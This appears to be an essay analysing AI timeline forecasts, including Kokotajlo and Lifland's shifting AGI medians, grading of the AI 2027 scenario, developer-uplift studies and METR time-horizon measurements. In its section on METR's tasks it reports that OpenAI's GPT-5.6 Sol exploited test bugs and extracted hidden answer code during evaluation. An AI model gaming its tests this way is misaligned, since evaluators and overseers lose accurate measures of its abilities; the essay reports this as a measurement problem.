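Kokotajlo and Lifland have published an unusually full record of their forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The final row below is calculated from their later report that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

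| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
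| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough because Kokotajlo's first two come from the probabilities he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not AGI itself. Even so, his largest change, from about 2050 to 2030, came more than four years before METR published its time-horizon series. Lifland doesn't remember exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI soon.

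Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row. A forecaster who uses all the evidence each time should be about as likely to move later as earlier at the next step, so five moves in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16. This is a weak sign that he was adjusting too slowly, and his next two changes were to later dates.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never a confident prediction. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication his median had moved later, but pushing the story back a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The team still regarded 2027 as close to the most likely single year.

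The forecasts for automated coding changed even faster. These are the dates based on Lifland's settings or his own judgement:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 time-horizon model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | |
| Same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 | Mistakes found in the model |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 | A rebuilt model |
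| Lifland's own median, before April 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | A different milestone, with an adjustment by hand |
| Lifland's own median, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Faster measured progress |

The corrections, which included fixing the bug that titotal found, moved the first date 27 months later without any new information about AI.

The December 2025 rebuild had a similar effect. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling of how AI speeds up research changed its views more than new evidence did. Anyone who followed only the headline dates could have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply in 2025, but the dates moved mostly because the equations had changed.

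In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their doubling times to fit new METR results, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also lowered his threshold, which was a matter of judgement. But Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the group reported no change to his threshold, so the faster growth METR measured probably explains most of the shift.

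In August the AI Futures Project again moved its dates slightly earlier. It now estimated when an automated coder would arrive in three ways: from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was surprised that all three gave nearly the same date. For uplift, he put the present speed-up at 2 and the target at 20, and he estimated that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

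Kokotajlo thought the agreement was a reason for somewhat more confidence. It would be a stronger reason if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

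The group also clarified in August that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI development. Only some members had assumed this before, so part of any difference from earlier medians may come from the change in the question.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* made many predictions that people can check before AGI arrives. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its grading of the predictions for 2025 and estimated that actual progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August its estimate had risen to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

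The group turns this pace into a date by dividing the time an event took in the scenario by the estimated pace. Twenty months in the scenario become about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 months at 60%. On this basis, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2027 at 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Part of the increase from 65% to 75% may be due to changes in grading. In August the AI Futures Project dropped the older predictions about benchmarks and computation, and began grading the speed-up from publicly available AI separately from the speed-up inside companies. The result also depends on which measures the group includes and how it averages them. Progress in uplift looked particularly slow, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI helped researchers at the start of the scenario.

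Some specific predictions did well. The scenario put China's best AI about six months behind the leading American company's, and a later analysis found a gap of about seven months. The group considered the early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 section did worse. It predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. The group also judged that leading companies had not reached the level of security the scenario described. The scenario's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey used to measure it.

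The group graded its own work, but it published its misses and concluded that events were running behind the scenario overall. The larger problem is that the scenario mostly has AI getting steadily better at coding and research until the end of 2026, which many forecasters who expect AGI much later would also have predicted. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI research then speeds up so much that coding automation leads to superintelligence within about a year, and a good score for 2025 does little to test that claim.

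In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't know when he wrote it could mistake it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. Alexander wrote that post while helping to publish the new scenario, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo says he based the 2021 story almost entirely on intuition, so if it was as good as Alexander thought, it is evidence for Kokotajlo's judgement but not for timeline models.

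### Experts who expected too little

Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how well AI would do by the middle of 2025 on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The Institute also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the forecasters gave to the actual outcomes.

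| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they amount to fewer than four separate mistakes. But the institute's 2026 panel seems to have made a similar mistake, since the best time horizon had almost reached the panel's year-end forecast by May.

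On the measures that anyone has scored, progress has been slower than *AI 2027* described and faster than most experts expected. This is some reason to doubt the latest arrival dates from expert panels, but it's hard to say how much earlier they should be, because AI can improve quickly on exam questions while remaining poor at much of the work people are paid to do. Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, admitted in July 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. He moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to about 2050, though results on those tests could not establish whether ten years was the right adjustment.

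## What experiments and workplace data show so far

The feedback models require an estimate of how much AI speeds up the work of building better AI, which test scores don't provide. Researchers can measure this speed-up, or uplift, before anyone builds AGI. Most measurements cover programming, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

### METR's randomised trial

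*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had on average five years' experience with the large open-source projects they worked on. They listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined each job before the coin flip, they couldn't seem more productive by splitting it up or writing longer code.

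Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The table's last column converts each change in time into the uplift that models use, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61 |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
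| Programmers' impression afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| Measurement | 19% longer | 0.84 |

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. That mistake is a reason to distrust other self-reports, including the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported. If the engineers overrated AI by the same ratio, their true uplift would be about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether the ratio applies to other people and newer tools.

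The confidence interval runs from tasks taking 2% longer with AI to 39% longer, or an uplift of 0.72 to 0.98. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. They warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial therefore gives a fairly good estimate of uplift for one kind of work in early 2025, and a much weaker one for research at an AI company.

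### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 jobs. AI shortened jobs by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, which gives uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to jobs taking 9% longer, so neither result rules out a slowdown. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it called them only very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the returning programmers' result as essentially unchanged, apparently by mistake, since it went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second.

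The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Withholding such jobs from a trial can hide a large uplift. In a hypothetical case, a programmer has nine jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the programmer withholds the tenth job, the trial finds an uplift of exactly 1, meaning no speedup. But someone without AI might never have attempted the 20-hour job, in which case 1.9 exaggerates what AI adds. Some of METR's programmers said that AI had changed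 the kinds of jobs they took on, so even if they withheld nothing, it would be unclear which jobs to count.

Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard for them to report the time they spent on each job. One programmer completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI.

Selection had already affected the first trial to some degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he kept jobs out of the study if they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. For the second experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and finds a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. The author favoured high values to explore how much speed-up selection could have hidden, so the upper end is not a best guess.

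METR is considering several new study designs. One would assign each person to work either entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop people from choosing tasks based on whether they can use AI for them, but would probably deter even more of AI's keenest users from taking part. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of the work. This addresses the problem of people changing which tasks they do, but again relies on their impressions.

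### A company that set out to double its output

Workplace records include people who would refuse to give up AI, but the people in them were not randomly assigned to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and did not limit spending on AI tools. The study used records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

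Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two other methods, which compared AI users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave multiples of 1.14 and 1.18, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but the estimates still leave a wide range for the true effect.

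The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was about 44% in repositories started since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, without clear statistical support. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown in mature projects.

Reviewing the code became the main difficulty. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%. The company relied increasingly on AI to review the rest. The share of changes it had to reverse did not rise, but that figure would not capture slower damage to quality. *Vibe Coding* cites less reassuring data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. In that data, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several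 times faster than individual output.

Feedback models also need the growth rate of uplift, and He and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the growth came from better AI. They tried to measure the effect of three Anthropic models released during the study, but a fake release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more each month, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of practice from those of better models. The distinction matters for a forecast because gains from practice should level off once everyone is experienced, while gains from better models could continue.

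### From written code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They used records of who used AI and a matched comparison to estimate its effect on commits, which are saved changes to code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The total increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

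The gains were much smaller later in the process. MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The release figures differ, but in both accounts most of the increase disappears before software reaches users. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

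One reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it. If coding takes a share c of the time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − c + c / k)

Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up only one part of a process. If coding takes half the time and becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only double its speed. Anthropic has met this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because its staff now struggle to review everything Claude writes.

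Demirer and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This is the σ of the growth equation, applied here to AI and people. A value this low means that each is a poor substitute for the other. If AI and human effort have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. In Epoch's GATE model, using 0.25 would lower the gain from unlimited AI labour on a third of tasks from about 1.9-fold to 1.14-fold.

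The 0.25 estimate is not necessarily a permanent limit. The company that He and colleagues studied dealt with its shortage of reviewers by automating much of the reviewing. As AI takes over more steps, there are fewer places where people can slow the work down. The estimate is useful for predicting the effect of better coding tools alone, but much less useful for predicting the effect of AI that can also choose projects and check its own work.

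### Putting the measured uplift into a forecast

The table uses Kokotajlo's uplift method to show how much these measurements affect the estimated date. It keeps his target of 20 and still doubles the amount above 1 every five months, but it replaces his August 2026 starting value of 2 with the measured values. The starting dates are November 2025 for METR's second experiment, April 2026 for He and colleagues, and May 2026 for Demirer and colleagues.

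| Starting value | Uplift | Date it reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, new programmers | 1.04 | July 2029 |
| He and colleagues, lowest estimate | 1.14 | March 2029 |
| METR, returning programmers | 1.22 | July 2028 |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 1.3 | November 2028 |
| He and colleagues, main estimate | 1.46 | July 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's own estimate | 2 | May 2028 |
| He and colleagues, total rise in pull requests | 2.09 | January 2028 |
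| Demirer and colleagues, commits | 2.8 | October 2027 |

These figures measure different things, and commits are a poor measure of productivity. Still, the resulting dates span less than two years, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting uplift. But the formula gives no date for an uplift of 1 or less, and METR's intervals include such values.

The growth rate matters much more than the starting value. If the uplift above 1 doubled every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's own starting value would give early 2030. None of these studies measures that rate well. METR's two experiments can't provide it, because the first found a slowdown and the second lost many of the people and tasks that would have benefited most. The studies narrow the estimates of present uplift somewhat but leave the assumed five-month doubling almost untested.

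### Measures from inside AI companies

Uplift at the leading AI companies may be higher than at an ordinary software firm, because their staff can use new models first. But *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence available to outsiders as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by these companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*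 gives the starting point as 1% in March. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal documents, and said it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't read those records, repeat the ratings, or check how Anthropic divided its research into pieces of work. A different division could change the percentage a great deal.

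The index comes close to measuring an input of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the share of research tasks that AI can do, but the same share is compatible with different research speeds. Suppose the percentages refer to the time people would have spent without AI. If the work Claude leads takes people no time and AI saves no time elsewhere, research becomes 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halves the time spent on the 64% of work where it only collaborates, research becomes 2.4 times as fast. The index can also jump after a modest improvement in AI if a lot of work was just below the level that counts as "leading".

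Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in the overall pace of its progress. That may be out of date. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that by early November the company had acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. This acknowledgment is weaker evidence than a measurement, and a doubled pace wouldn't mean that AI had doubled the speed of research, since companies also add chips and staff.

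METR has since reported from inside Anthropic, giving forecasters a more independent source than the company's own account. Zvi says many people reconsidered their timelines in response. He thought much of that change should have come months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. Whether he is right depends on how far one trusts companies to measure themselves, and METR's first trial is a reason for caution about impressions from the people using the tools.

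Data on how OpenAI's staff use AI for real research tasks led Ramez Naam to a different conclusion. In September he read the trend as flat. In a November article he wrote that the length of tasks AI completed at an 80% success rate had grown from June to October, but far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He found a similar contrast in data from Google. He used little data from Anthropic because it hadn't released comparably detailed figures.

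If Naam is right, the conversion between test results and real work is the parameter most affected. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months on tests but every 12 months on real research. The gap then grows fourfold each year, so a threshold that was right last year is two doublings too low this year. Going from one-hour to one-month tasks would take about two and a half years at the first rate and more than seven at the second. But four months at one company is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and outsiders can't tell whether staff gave the AI harder work as it improved, which would make its measured success rise more slowly than its ability.

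In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply a much smaller gap, with each point of capability adding 9% to research effort when it would need to add 15%. If both mean the same thing by strength, Naam's range implies that each point adds only 1.5% to 3%, which would multiply research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points Cunningham and colleagues examined. That is close to the main estimate of He and colleagues, and far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Much of the disagreement about whether AI's self-improvement can sustain itself may therefore depend on which uplift figure one believes.

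### Handing agents a whole research question

Faster coding doesn't show whether AI can decide which research to do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an AI agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and more credit to run experiments. The agent had internet access but couldn't look up the answer. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

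The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design.

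Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first agent's software caused them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though the scores were low enough that mild bias probably didn't decide the result. Blind review also has weaknesses. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

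The result is evidence that research taste, one of the AI Futures Model's inputs, lagged well behind engineering in mid-2026. It is therefore also evidence against treating progress in coding as progress in research as a whole. It fits Anthropic's index, because an agent can lead many separate tasks without being able to carry a project from question to answer. But two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, since agents that succeed half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. A single round of tests also can't show how fast taste is improving, and the AI Futures Model needs that rate to produce a date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

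## Which future observations would separate the models

A new measurement narrows a forecast only if rival models predicted different values for it. The likelihood ratio measures how much the new evidence should count. It is the probability of the observation if one model is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, or a probability of about 91% for the favoured model.

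Failing a test can be much stronger evidence about when AGI will arrive than passing it. The discussion under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptic's essay about near-term AGI, uses chess as an example. If computers couldn't play chess well, that would be strong evidence that AGI isn't close, but IBM's Deep Blue played well in 1996 and AGI didn't follow.

### Steady or accelerating growth

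If the time horizon now doubles every 4.2 months, it will keep doing so under steady growth. On the accelerating curve used in AI 2027, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The two curves start close together, and the measurements are noisy. METR's interval for the Mythos preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5.

The table's last column assumes that the first and last readings both have intervals this wide and that their errors are independent. It gives the likelihood ratio in favour of acceleration if the last reading falls exactly on the accelerating curve.

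| Time from now | Growth if steady | Growth if accelerating | Gap between the curves | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7-fold | 9-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.06 |
| 18 months | 20-fold | 40-fold | 2-fold | 1.7 |
| 24 months | 53-fold | 263-fold | 5-fold | 18 |

After a year, someone who began with even odds would still be close to 50%. After two years they would be at about 95%, but only if they were sure that the doubling time had started at 4.2 months. Steady growth with a doubling every three months, which is close to METR's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024, gives 256-fold growth in two years, almost the same as the accelerating curve. During those two years, the two curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.8. A single reading after two years therefore barely separates steady from accelerating growth, and forecasters would need a series of precise readings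 to detect the acceleration.

METR gives every model the same tasks, so some errors cancel when forecasters compare models. If it overestimates the length of all its tasks, every horizon rises and the growth rate doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's testers were more skilled on the longer tasks. If they were, those tasks would take a typical expert longer than recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. METR could settle this by releasing data on the testers' skill.

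A slowdown would be easier to detect than an acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. One year after the slowdown began, threefold and tenfold growth would differ by a factor of 3.3. With the same measurement errors, a measurement that exactly matched one of the two predictions would favour that prediction by about five to one.

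Bold predictions can fail even sooner. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the accelerating line on the AI 2027 graph reached four hours, almost ten times as long, by the end of 2025. This was strong evidence against the line but weaker evidence against the forecasting model, because the forecasters had drawn the graph with the wrong settings.

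### Where METR's tasks run out

All these calculations assume that METR can still measure the best models. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved most of it.

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. An AI with a 50% chance of passing each one would pass at least four about 19% of the time. METR therefore calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

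In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes revising her forecast after a noisy estimate. In January she expected the longest 50% horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. A few weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided that her forecast was much too low. But the interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was close to the estimate for the previous Opus model. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for the Mythos preview, which gives some support to the early revision by Cotra, who now works at METR.

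Cheating can affect horizon estimates more than the shortage of long tasks does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR counted cheating attempts, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 19 months of growth at 4.2 months per doubling. METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

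The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

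This makes the recent speed-up more impressive, if it is real. By Lee's figures, the best models took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, mostly across the easy stretch. They then took 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an 18-fold increase across the harder stretch. Even if Opus 4.6's true figure was 5 hours, the increase was more than sevenfold.

METR can add longer tasks, but the cost rises with their length. At $150 an hour, paying three people to attempt each of 30 one-month tasks would cost about $2.3 million. One-year tasks would cost $27 million, and the human results would take a year to collect. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027.

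METR has continued so far, publishing new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress on some tasks with checkable answers still looked exponential, but the models did worse at tasks that required judgement. METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

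The judgement tasks are closer to the research taste that the AI Futures Model requires, but their results are hard to put into an equation. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a change in verbal grades.

### What would change forecasters' minds

At the end of 2025, in the AI Futures Project's post on its new model, Kokotajlo listed the evidence he was waiting for. Besides the time-horizon trend, he wanted repeated studies of coding uplift, data on revenue growth, and a measure of how much AI systems' results improve with more time to work.

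He would prefer to extrapolate uplift if somebody had run a high-quality study every six months for several years. The trials and workplace studies so far don't form such a series.

Revenue is easier to measure. Kokotajlo said that revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to an earlier date, and twofold or less to a later one. Revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so those rates would bring it to about $80 billion or $40 billion a year later. If the rates continued, it would reach $100 trillion in early 2032 or early 2038, respectively. Anthropic's recent stock market listing should make part of this evidence more reliable, since listed companies have to publish regular accounts.

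METR's expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, partly supplies the third item. METR asks how much money an AI and a human expert would each need to achieve the same improvement. AI is usually cheaper for small improvements and people for large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while people would achieve about 4% for the same money. The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

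Repeated measurements of this kind could test the argument for infinite time horizons. If AI is about to surpass people on projects of every length, each new model's returns should fall off more slowly as budgets grow, until people no longer do better at any budget. If AI is only getting cheaper at small improvements, its returns will still fall off sharply. One contest is too little evidence, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

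Sceptics mostly want other kinds of evidence. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human comparison group was small and biased. METR itself says that mistakes rarely have serious consequences in its tasks. It also found that AI results look much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

Reliability is one of the harder requirements to test. An evaluator would need roughly 300 varied tasks of similar length to have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from an AI that fails 1% of the time. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. A few faulty tasks could also make a perfect AI appear to fail.

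Data from real work have begun to meet the demand for evidence outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents finished research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing METR's success curve through each month's two figures, with the tasks placed in the middle of their ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests. But on the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are a long extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more, but they fit Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly. Someone who expects people to check AI's work could therefore find these data encouraging,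 while someone who wants AI to work unsupervised could find them disappointing.

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people much effort to correct.

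The sceptic also asks for economic results, meaning profits for the businesses that use AI. Growth in AI companies' revenue wouldn't count, since customers can spend heavily on tools that don't raise their profits. This demand remains largely unmet, since the extra code written with AI hasn't measurably raised the use of apps.

Another common demand is that AI learn new skills from a few examples, as people do. Kokotajlo has seen many supposed limits of AI disappear, but considers learning on the job and learning from little data the two most plausible remaining ones. In April 2025 the best models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which each rule has to be inferred from a few examples. Scores on this family of puzzles have risen sharply since then, so the demand has been partly met. But developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand, so a high score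 doesn't show how much data the model needs to learn something unfamiliar.

The essay warns that forecasters can avoid being proved wrong by moving their dates back each year or by explaining a failure afterwards. Sceptics can similarly set a harder requirement each time AI meets one. Both sides' claims would be easier to test if they stated a measurement, a number and a deadline in advance, as Kokotajlo did for revenue.

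A threshold agreed in advance is of limited use if nobody can measure precisely whether it has been reached. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic plans extra safeguards for when AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and that the company said in August it hadn't reached that point. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, so the company could have been below or above the threshold.

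### What only AI companies can publish

METR based that estimate on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, growth without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

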